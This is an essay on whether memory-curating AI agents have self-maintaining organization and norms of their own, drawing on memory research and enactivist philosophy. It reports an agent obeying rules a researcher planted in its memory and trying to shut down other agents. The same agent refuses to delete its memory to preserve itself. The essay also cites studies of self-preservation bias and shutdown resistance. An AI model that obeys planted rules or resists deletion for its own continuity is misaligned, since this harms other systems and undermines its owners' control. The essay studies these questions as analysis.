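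Agents that curate their memory can have autopoietic closure in Tallam's sense, which gives their developers a reason to watch what they store. But the memory loop can run for months without maintaining any part of the system it runs on. For example, an agent whose notes gradually confirmed one another's errors would clearly have Tallam's closure, but the errors would not help keep its harness running.

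## Where the standards of curation come from

Judging that a stored note is an error, or that a deletion was good, requires a standard. The enzyme lactase is worth keeping for a bacterium because the bacterium's own upkeep depends on it, which makes the standard an intrinsic norm. A note could be worth keeping in the same sense only if the standard for keeping it came from the agent's own organization. An agent can get its standards from written instructions, training, or rules it has stored for itself.

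Written instructions are the easiest source of these standards to find. *AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose prompt includes the sentence "You must delete duplicate memory entries!" When that agent deletes a duplicate, it is following a researcher's instruction. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that curation can look like an agent's own initiative even when a prompt drives all of it.

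Instructions still leave much to the model's judgment. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the LoCoMo conversations, in which a man called Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later a second dog, Scout. An untrained model had instructions for adding, updating and deleting notes, but it had to judge whether the two statements conflicted. It treated them as a conflict, deleted two notes about Buddy and added one about Scout.

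Developers can improve this judgment with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The scoring rule is the standard during training, and its effects remain in the weights afterwards.

### AgeMem, a curator trained by reward

*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) introduces AgeMem, which trains one model to manage both its memory store and its context window using six operations.

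| Operation | Acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Memory store | Saves a new entry |
| Update | Memory store | Rewrites an existing entry |
| Delete | Memory store | Removes an entry |
| Retrieve | Context window | Copies in the stored entries most similar to a query |
| Summary | Context window | Replaces part of the conversation with a summary |
| Filter | Context window | Removes messages that resemble a description the model supplies |

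Each training run is built around one question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The run has three stages:

1. The agent has a casual conversation that gradually reveals the relevant facts. It hasn't seen the question yet, so it has to guess what will be worth storing.
2. The software clears the context window but keeps the store. It then sends distracting messages, which the agent should filter out or summarize.
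3. The question arrives, and the agent has to retrieve what it stored and answer.

Clearing the window after the first stage means the agent can't answer from leftover conversation. The store itself starts empty in every run.

At the end, the agent receives a single reward:

$$R = w_{\text{task}}R_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{context}}R_{\text{context}} + w_{\text{memory}}R_{\text{memory}} + P$$

The three coefficients $w$ set how much each part counts.

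- $R_{\text{task}}$ is a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the answer matches the expected one. Giving no answer scores −1. This is the dominant part.
- $R_{\text{context}}$ averages three scores: how much of the token budget is left, whether the agent summarized or filtered before the window overflowed, and whether the question's key terms are still in the window.
- $R_{\text{memory}}$ averages three others: the share of new entries that are of high quality, whether the agent updated or deleted anything, and how relevant the retrieved entries are to the question.
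- $P$ subtracts 1 for taking too many turns and 0.5 for overflowing the window.

Suppose an agent adds four entries, three of them high-quality, deletes one entry, and retrieves entries with a relevance of 0.8. Its $R_{\text{memory}}$ is (0.75 + 1 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.85. Without the deletion it would be 0.52. Deleting a vital entry earns the same credit as deleting a useless one, although the agent would usually then lose its score for the answer. An entry counts as high-quality if a language model that has seen the question and the expected answer labels it so.

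Training then compares several runs on the same question. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four runs scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the best run's advantage would be 0.3 / 0.258, or about 1.16. Every action in that run gets that same advantage, from the first saved note to the final answer. The agent thus learns what to store in the first stage from the outcome of the third, but training also reinforces any useless steps in a successful run.

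Yu and colleagues tested two small open models on five benchmarks. The table gives average scores.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| AgeMem's operations, untrained | 33.4 | 45.6 |
| Best competing memory system | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| AgeMem's operations, trained | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The training used only HotpotQA, but both models also improved on the other four benchmarks, one of which consists of chores in a simulated household. The smaller model gained only one point on HotpotQA and much more on the others. So the models didn't just learn which facts HotpotQA's questions tend to cover.

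Training also changed how the models curated their memory. On HotpotQA, the larger model's additions rose from 0.92 to 1.64 per run, and its deletions rose from almost none to 0.08. The rewards for context and memory also helped with the task. When Yu and colleagues removed them and scored only the answer, the judge's rating fell from 0.544 to 0.509.

### Two simpler rewards

Memory-R1 trains a memory manager that can add, update or delete entries, or do nothing. After each choice, a second model with fixed weights answers a question from the resulting store. The manager earns a reward only if that answer exactly matches the reference answer, so nobody has to label individual edits as good or bad. In an example about Andrew's dogs, Buddy and Scout, the trained manager correctly updated the note about Buddy to mention Scout.

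Yan and colleagues needed only 152 questions for training. On LoCoMo, a judge model gave their full system a score of 62.7, compared with 45.7 for Mem0 running on the same language model. A version trained to imitate GPT-5's choices scored 58.8. Better curation accounts for only part of these gains, because the researchers also trained the model that selects from the retrieved notes and answers the questions.

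AtomMem's reward is simpler still because it depends only on task success. Removing the trained agent's update operation lowered its scores on three question-answering benchmarks by 4.9 to 7.2 points, while removing deletion lowered them by only 0.2 to 1.3. The facts in these tasks rarely conflict, and the store had room for all of them, so useless entries did little harm.

Huo and colleagues then limited the store to 20 entries and retrained the agent, which learned to delete and update more often and to add less. They had also changed the prompt to encourage deletion, so the limit may not explain the whole shift. Either way, the researchers changed what counted as good curation by changing the agent's circumstances. They also emptied the store before each new task, so the agent couldn't have earned any reward by preserving it for later tasks.

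### A good deletion, and for whom

Deleting Buddy was a mistake because someone might ask how many dogs Andrew has. If the training questions had only been about his latest dog, the deletion would have done no harm, and training would not have discouraged it. Either way, the agent would have kept running. In these three systems, then, the norm is derived, because a good deletion is one that helps with a task someone else chose.

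The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agent-curated memory as a "self-governing engine", while listing task outcomes, utility and internal critiques as the signals that steer it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) asks whether an agent can evaluate its own behavior and, separately, whether the criteria come from the agent. Reinforcement learning does well on the first question, because the agent learns from the delayed consequences of its actions, but its criteria come from a reward function that somebody else wrote. Internal critiques, such as the verbal appraisals in OpenLife, also show that an agent evaluates itself, but not that the criteria are its own.

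### Didn't evolution do the same to bacteria?

A defender of the agent can reply that organisms didn't choose their standards either. Natural selection favored bacteria that made lactase when lactose was available, much as AgeMem's training favored runs that stored the right facts. If an outside origin is enough to make a norm derived, the bacterium's norms are derived too, and origin doesn't distinguish them from the agent's.

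This reply works against anyone who relies on origins, but the organizational account relies on what sustains a norm now. If a bacterium living on lactose came together by chance, with no ancestors, lactase would be just as good for it as for any other such bacterium, since it would starve without the enzyme.

The history of trained weights shouldn't count against them either. After training ends, the model keeps combining notes about Buddy and Scout without a scoring program, so in that limited sense the standard has become the agent's own.

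But the weights that carry this disposition don't depend on the model's curation. A model that deletes the wrong notes all year has the same weights in December as in January. Trained weights therefore fail the organizational test, regardless of who trained them.

Good curation does help preserve the weights indirectly, because customers pay for agents that remember well and companies retire models that don't. But this doesn't make the standard of good curation the model's own. Farmers similarly keep dairy cows that give plenty of milk, so a high yield helps a cow stay alive, but it is still the farmer's standard. We can tell because the cow also has standards of her own, by which producing so much milk that she becomes ill is bad, however pleased the farmer is. She would still have a body to maintain if nobody wanted milk, but it is hard to see what would make one note better than another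 if nobody wanted anything from the model, except perhaps in a small loop of text whose lines preserve each other.

An agent that kept training on its own results would be a harder case, because bad curation could damage its weights. A reward function would still determine which changes counted as improvements. Some researchers have replaced external rewards with internal ones, such as a reward for getting better at predicting the environment. Rafiee and Sutton see this as a step toward more agent-centered standards, but conclude that no AI system yet has norms that arise from its own organization.

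### When the agent rewrites its own rules

So far the standards have stayed the same while the notes changed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates changes to a memory's contents from changes to the rules that manage it. For example, the agent Reflexion writes down lessons from its failures, which adds to its memory but doesn't change the rules. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for a memory that evolves by itself. The system has to retain a revised rule, and that rule has to affect later memory operations.

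For example, this could happen with the customer file if the agent kept a rule about what to save and could edit that rule.

| Session | Rule at the start | What happens | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save contact preferences only. | The user mentions that Acme wants phone calls and disputes its March invoice. | Acme: prefers phone calls. |
| 2 | Save contact preferences only. | The user asks which invoice Acme disputed, and the agent can't answer. | New rule: Save contact preferences and disputed invoices. |
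| 3 | Save contact preferences and disputed invoices. | The user mentions that Birch wants letters and disputes its May invoice. | Birch: prefers letters; disputes May invoice. |

Under the old rule, the agent would have left out Birch's dispute. In session 3, it included the dispute because of a sentence it had written itself.

The agent changed the rule because it treated an unanswered question as a failure. That standard might also be in the store, perhaps as "Change any rule that leaves a question unanswered," but then something led the agent to write that line. The store was once empty, so its first rule must have come from outside it, from the weights, the prompt or something a user said.

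That doesn't settle the matter, because the answer to the argument from natural selection was that origins don't count. A bacterium's history also goes back to things that weren't bacteria. The answer here depends on what sustains the rule about invoices now, which an investigator could check with the same deletion test as for the two lines that preserve each other. If the agent writes a similar rule the next time it can't answer a question, even with its other stored rules deleted, then its weights and its user's questions are enough to sustain the rule.

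Existing systems that revise their own rules depend more obviously on outside standards. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) starts with four written skills for inserting, updating, deleting and skipping. After every 100 steps of training, a language model called the designer examines questions the system got wrong, along with the correct answers, and makes up to three changes to the skills. If performance drops, the software can restore an earlier set. The designer itself stays the same throughout, and its changes have to improve performance on questions with known answers.

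In *AdaMem* (2026), an agent stores a policy on what to remember about a user and revises it in response to feedback. When users explicitly stated what they wanted, the policy's agreement with their intended preferences rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth. With only implicit feedback, agreement reached 63.3%, and 46.1% of the substantive revisions moved the policy further from what the user wanted. Such revisions are mistakes by the user's standard, but they don't endanger the agent.

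An agent that curates its own memory may still store rules that someone else controls. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports staged attacks on working agents. In one, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for a chat server and to save a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules and tried to shut down other agents.

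### Setting the store against the task

In ordinary work, keeping a good memory store helps an agent do its job well, so watching it curate can't show whether it does so for the sake of the store or the job. An experiment would have to separate the two, for example with a user's final job that needs more disk space, which the agent can get only by deleting its memory store. An agent that curates for the sake of the job should delete the store. If it keeps the store and lets the job fail, its curation is following some other standard.

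The experiment would need several controls:

- **No later work.** The agent has to know that no further tasks will come. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues that agents resist shutdown because a running system can achieve its goals and a stopped one can't, and not because of any survival instinct. An agent that expects more work has the same sort of reason to keep its notes.
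- **Someone else's store.** In half of the runs, the files to delete should belong to another agent. General caution about permanent deletion would protect both stores equally.
- **Clear authority.** The request has to come from the agent's real owner, since refusing a stranger may simply protect the owner's property.
- **No suggestive text.** Some runs should leave out any self-description that tells the agent its files are its continuity.

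*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar role reversal to study the replacement of whole models. A model recommends whether to keep the current system or switch to a new one, sometimes as the current system and sometimes as the candidate. If it favors keeping the current system only when it is that system, it shows a bias toward its own survival. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2% better, which left room to argue either way.

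Even a clear refusal to delete its memory store would show only that the agent had a standard other than the task. A programmer can make a folder undeletable with one line of code, but that doesn't give the folder an intrinsic norm. The experimenters would still have to find out whether the agent's own upkeep sustained the refusal.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) did set survival against an assigned task, in a simulated world where agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o and three smaller models obeyed 33.3% of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. But the threat was to a simulated body, not a memory store. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that studies of resistance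 to shutdown can't yet separate self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler behavior triggered by their dramatic scenarios.

The closest cases again involve Ash, which had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, demanded a series of amends. Ash removed the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. When Alex demanded that it delete all of `MEMORY.md`, Ash first offered to do so and then refused, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". It still refused after another agent argued that wiping a memory doesn't end an identity.

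Alex wasn't Ash's owner, and the demand was out of proportion to the offense, so Ash's refusal may not show that it put its memory store first. A human assistant might also refuse to shred an employer's records to placate an angry stranger.

In a separate test, someone impersonated Ash's owner by using the owner's display name in a new private channel. Ash accepted the false identity and, on that person's instructions, deleted its memory, its tool settings and the file that defined its character. The two incidents differed in too many ways to count as a controlled comparison, but they are consistent with an agent that protects its files from strangers unless it thinks the request comes from its owner.

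## Self-maintenance in habits, life stories and networks of ideas

An agent that edits its notes doesn't maintain its weights, chips or power supply, which counts heavily against the comparison with a cell. But living things also maintain patterns that aren't made of cells, such as habits. Someone who gets up at six to write will probably be sleepy by ten, and going to bed at ten makes it easier to get up at six. Each habit supports the other, so if the person drops one for a few weeks, both may lapse.

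The best case for saying that an agent can maintain itself seems to be that closure may occur at levels above metabolism, in patterns of behavior, a life story or a network of ideas. If an agent is one of these patterns, it could maintain itself without maintaining a body.

### Habits that persist through practice

Barandiaran, who helped write the three conditions for agency, has developed this idea for behavior and calls it sensorimotor autonomy. According to Tomczyk, he argues that a theory limited to the production of material parts overlooks other levels at which a system can be autonomous. At the sensorimotor level, an animal's movements change what it senses, which guides its next movements. The basic unit is the habit, a pattern of sensing and moving that persists because the animal keeps performing it. Habits that support one another would form a network, much as chemical reactions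 do in a cell.

Such a network could have norms that differ from the body's. Staying up until three is bad for the habit of getting up early, even if it does the body no harm. Smoking harms the body, but each cigarette strengthens the habit.

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) simulates a robot with light sensors and motors to show that a habit can sustain itself. The paper compares the robot's habits to a path across a field. The more people use the path, the less grass grows on it, and the more likely the next person is to take it.

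The robot's controller has no goal and receives no reward. As the robot moves, the controller creates "nodes", each of which records the state of the sensors and motors at one moment and how that state was changing. When the robot returns to a similar state, the nearby nodes make its motors change as they did before. They also draw the robot toward states it has already been in.

Each node has a weight $w$, which starts at 0 and determines how much the node counts. It changes at the rate

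$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -1 + 10c$$

where $c$ measures how close the robot's present state is to the recorded one, from 0 (far away) to 1 (identical). Suppose the robot drives in a loop and spends one unit of time per lap in exactly the recorded state. If a lap takes 8 units, the node loses 8 and gains 10, so it ends each lap stronger. If a lap takes 12 units, it loses 2 per lap. A new node that the robot doesn't revisit for 1,000 units ends up with about 15% of its original influence.

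Egbert and Barandiaran ran three experiments.

- **One light on a line.** For 20 units of time, the researchers drove the robot back and forth on one side of the light. When the controller took over, the robot continued at about the same rhythm and distance. It did so again after they moved it back to its starting point.
- **Training on a flat surface.** They trained robots for 100 units to approach or avoid a light, then let the controller take over and moved each robot to a random spot every 50 units. The trained behavior outlasted the time in which unvisited nodes would have faded.
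- **No training.** They started a robot with 5,000 random nodes. It settled into repeated paths, which they sorted by eye into five kinds, including a square with rounded corners around the light.

In the second experiment, the nodes made the robot drive in a way that returned it to the states that strengthened the nodes. Egbert and Barandiaran therefore say that the habit includes the driving and the light as well as the nodes. If the robot could not drive that way, the nodes would fade and the habit would end.

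The model is a proof of concept. The robot can't run out of energy, and the experiments show little about how habits support one another. Some habits also gave way to others. For example, one robot circled tightly but drifted toward the light until different nodes took over. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for autonomy or a self-regulating system of habits is needed.

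### Is a frequently used memory a habit?

Several memory systems strengthen an entry each time the agent retrieves it and let unused entries fade. *HeLa-Mem* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) does this with the links between entries, using a principle from neuroscience often put as "neurons that fire together wire together". When a search returns two memories together, the software adds 0.02 to the weight of the link between them, and otherwise the link weakens.

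A strong link also helps to bring both memories up again. If one matches a question well, the search raises the other's score in proportion to the link's weight. When Zhu and colleagues turned this feature off, the average score on LoCoMo fell from 34.74 to 32.19. The link therefore affects the search, and the search results strengthen the link.

But every search starts with a question, normally from a user. The robot's habit steers the robot back to the states that strengthen the habit, whereas a link between two memories about a user's dogs doesn't make the user ask about dogs. To complete the loop, the memory would have to influence the agent's actions, and those actions would have to bring back the situation in which the agent uses that memory.

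Stored rules come closer because they do influence actions. Xiong and colleagues found that agents repeat mistakes from stored examples and then store the results. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) adds that a mistaken rule might return even after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has a rule to search the cupboards before using the microwave. The agent follows the rule, and the software records its actions. Later the software deletes the rule, but a model that extracts lessons from the records finds the cupboard searches and writes the rule again.

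To look for this pattern, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. They then traced each new rule's ancestors, the earlier rules that had been in the agent's context window when it produced the records behind the new rule. In most of the six settings they logged, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points.

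This association doesn't prove that bad rules reproduce, because hard tasks could produce both the old flagged rule and the new one. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many rules were in each group. They have better evidence that storing rules can do harm. With the model Llama-4-Scout, an agent doing simulated household chores succeeded 26.7% of the time when it kept the rules it derived and 54.7% when it discarded them after each task. With a stronger model, the gap was only 3.3 percentage points.

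| Step in the loop | Robot's habit | Link in HeLa-Mem | Rule derived from past tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fades without use | Yes | Yes | Only if software prunes it |
| It affects what the system does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using it strengthens or recreates it | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Using it brings back the situation in which it applies | Yes | No: users choose the questions | No: researchers choose the tasks |

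An agent that sets its own tasks could supply the last step. For example, if an OpenLife agent's policy file favored writing essays, the agent might write more essays, fill its memory with records of them, and conclude from those records that its policy should favor essays. If the policy also faded without use, it would closely resemble the robot's habit. This would be true even if a programmer had made the policy fade, because Egbert and Barandiaran programmed their nodes to fade too.

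### Keeping up a life story

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that people make themselves the persons they are by understanding their lives as a continuing, mostly implicit story. Someone who trained as a nurse because of a sister's illness, and now hopes to run a clinic, connects their past, present and future, and those connections shape what they feel and do. Schechtman requires that the person be able to explain parts of the story when asked. The story must also fit the basic facts, so someone today who sincerely claims to have fought at Waterloo does not make that battle part of their life by believing it.

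Applied to an agent, Schechtman's view would imply that editing its record helps determine who the agent is, because the edits can connect its sessions as parts of a single life. The OpenLife agent sami made such a connection when it addressed its SOUL file to "the next self who wakes up". The two limits would also apply. If an agent deleted every record of its failures and then described itself as infallible, its story would contradict its transcripts.

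A story also contains standards for how its character behaves. If an agent's record describes it as keeping its promises, breaking one is out of character. But a novelist who writes a long detective series also maintains a record of the detective's past and corrects any chapter that contradicts it. A contradiction spoils the story without harming the detective, who has no interests outside the imaginations of the novelist and readers.

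Unlike the detective's biography, an agent's record affects what the agent does, so the agent is more than a character in a book. But Lewis's account of autoreflection explains this kind of loop without a self that has anything at stake. Schechtman's theory is about people, who already care what happens to them and whose stories organize that concern. It doesn't explain how a story could create such concern in a system that lacked it.

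### The notebook case

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who go to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries, and he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. In their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, and part of his mind is in the notebook.

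Clark and Chalmers don't think that every written record is part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts what he finds. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

Many agents meet these conditions at least as well as Otto does. The harness loads the main files automatically, and the model usually relies on them. The last condition would exclude some entries. For example, the agent Ash followed rules that a researcher had added to a linked document without Ash's knowledge. Apart from such entries, the argument supports treating the store as part of the agent's memory, so an agent that edits its store would be changing part of itself.

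The case shows where a memory can be located, but it doesn't supply a norm by which things go well or badly. A wrong address is bad for Otto because he wants to see the exhibition, and he would still have wants and a body if he lost the notebook. An agent that lost its memory store would keep the model's general abilities, but the only remaining purpose that the notes served may be the one its user gives it. The notebook extends the mind of someone for whom things already go well or badly, and it is disputed whether this is also true of an agent's store.

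Enactivists have another reason not to rely on the example. As Tomczyk explains, Clark and Chalmers identify a mental process by its function, regardless of what carries it out, while enactivists think the body matters. Enactivists also regard thinking as a relation between a system and its surroundings, so they don't ask whether it happens inside or outside the head.

### Ideas that help produce ideas

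Kauffman's networks of molecules suggest a way for thoughts to maintain one another. In *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, Gabora and Steel (2017) used a mathematical version of these networks to ask how a mind that only reacts to stimuli could become one that combines ideas. In *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, Vieira and Gabora (2026) apply the same mathematics to AI. They propose that consciousness requires this kind of closure, but their definition can also help with the narrower question of self-maintenance.

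A network has a food set, meaning the items that come from outside. It also has operations that turn items into new ones, and catalysts, which are items that enable an operation. In a mind, the items are ideas and the operations are steps of thought, such as drawing an analogy. A group of operations is a RAF set (short for "reflexively autocatalytic and foodset-derived") if it meets two conditions:

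- Every operation has at least one catalyst that is in the food set or that some operation in the group produces.
- Every ingredient is in the food set or can be built from it using only operations in the group.

For example, an agent that handles invoices for Acme could have a RAF set of three memory entries. Its food set would be the invoice log, Acme's emails and a calendar.

| Entry | Ingredients | Catalyst |
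|---|---|---|
| A: Acme complains when its invoice is late. | Emails, invoice log | C |
| B: Invoices are late when the month ends on a weekend. | Invoice log, calendar | A |
| C: May ends on a Sunday, so compare Acme's emails with the invoice log then. | Calendar | B |

Entry A leads the agent to find out why invoices are late, and it writes B. Entry B leads it to look for the next month that ends on a weekend, and it writes C. When the agent follows C, it notices the link between late invoices and complaints, and writes A if A is missing. The result is a loop:

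$$A \Rightarrow B \Rightarrow C \Rightarrow A$$

The three operations meet both conditions, since their ingredients all come from the food set and each catalyst comes from another of the operations. None of them could be left out, because the next one would lack its catalyst. If someone deletes A, the remaining entries can lead the agent to restore it, but if someone deletes all three, something outside has to restart the loop, such as a user who asks why Acme keeps complaining. The two files discussed earlier could preserve existing wording, but this loop can also produce new entries from raw records.

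The definition also allows much simpler cases, however, because a catalyst can come from the food set. If a user sends an email and asks the agent to make a note of it, the ingredient and the catalyst both come from outside, so this one operation is a RAF set. Vieira and Gabora say that a system achieves "constraint closure" when it contains a RAF set, so almost any agent that takes notes would achieve it. Montévil and Mossio's stricter definition excludes the single note, because no other constraint in the set helps to produce it, but could include the loop of three.

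Vieira and Gabora also simulated how such networks grow, using 20 items, three of them in the food set, and 50 possible operations. They varied the probability that a given item catalyzed a given operation. The largest RAF set had fewer than five operations when this probability was below about 12%, but quickly grew to include most of the 50 once it exceeded about 15%. An agent's notes might similarly change from a few isolated loops into one large network once enough of them prompted further notes. But the simulation used random connections, and nobody has measured how often real memory entries prompt one another.

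In Vieira and Gabora's view, today's AI systems form such networks only briefly. A prompt with a few examples can lead a language model to organize its processing around a new task, but that organization dissolves when the prompt changes, and it serves the user's goals rather than the system's own. A memory store could help with the first problem, since A, B and C outlast the session. For the second, Vieira and Gabora suggest building systems that detect inconsistencies among their own ideas and reorganize in response. Tao and colleagues' tests showed that current memory systems are poor at this.

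Vieira and Gabora also distinguish coherence from accuracy. If Acme's real complaint were about prices and the model kept misreading the emails, entry A would be false, but the loop could still restore it. Restoring it would be good for the loop even though it would be bad for the user. The loop's standard is closer to an intrinsic norm than anything in the notebook case, because it comes from how the entries depend on one another. But the entries are no more precarious than the lines in the two files, and the agent lacks adaptivity, since it does nothing to protect a failing loop.

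### Does it take a living body?

In people, all these patterns depend on a body that needs food, warmth and rest. An enactivist can argue that habits and life stories matter to us because we are alive. Tomczyk quotes the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins's remark that "with life, value leaks in". On this view, Otto's notebook and the early riser's routine have norms only because they belong to a creature that can be hungry, tired or ill. An agent with the same patterns but no body would have the form of a habit or a story, but nothing would be at stake for it.

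The enactivist has to show that the body's needs are the source of the norms. Showing that human habits depend on a body is not enough, because an agent's habits would depend on a data center, and a pattern can maintain itself at one level while something else supports it at a lower level.

A hunger striker puts a political commitment ahead of the body's needs, which shows that a norm at the level of a life story can override the norm of survival. But a hunger strike has force because the striker's body is at risk, so the example doesn't show that such norms could exist without bodily needs.

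Tomczyk argues that an agent need not be biologically alive. When a person works so closely with a device or computer program that each continually affects the other, Tomczyk thinks the pair can meet all three conditions for agency, although only the person is alive. Tomczyk's other example is a group. Tomczyk cites the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass on queues, where the rule of waiting one's turn comes from the people in line and governs what each of them does. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further and described social systems as made of acts of communication that lead to more such acts. The management theorist John Mingers objected that communication needs people, whom the social system doesn't produce.

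Both of Tomczyk's examples include living people, and Tomczyk acknowledges that the whole meets the conditions of normativity and asymmetry because of them. The examples therefore show that an agent need not itself be an organism, but not that it could lack living parts. Tomczyk leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment, but allows that one might someday be an autonomous agent. If the argument about devices is right, a person and an AI agent that share a memory store might already form one autonomous system, whose norms would come from the person.

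To decide between the two positions, researchers would need a system with no living parts and no user whose wishes could supply the norms. They could give several agents power, hardware and a stream of news but no tasks, and make stored entries fade unless the agents used them. All the agents would have the same weights. Three results would support the view that norms can arise without a body:

- The agents settle into different lasting patterns, and an agent that starts again with an empty store doesn't simply return to its old one. This would suggest that the patterns don't come from the weights alone.
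- When the researchers remove one part of a pattern, the remaining parts restore it.
- The agents act to save a pattern that is fading, even when their training favors doing something else.

If the patterns disappeared, or every agent developed the same one, there would be little reason to think the stores were sustaining norms of their own.

Even if all three results favored the agents, an enactivist could reply that losing a pattern is not bad for a system that can't suffer or die. But the enactivist would then have to explain why losing a habit or a life's project can be bad for a person whose body remains healthy.
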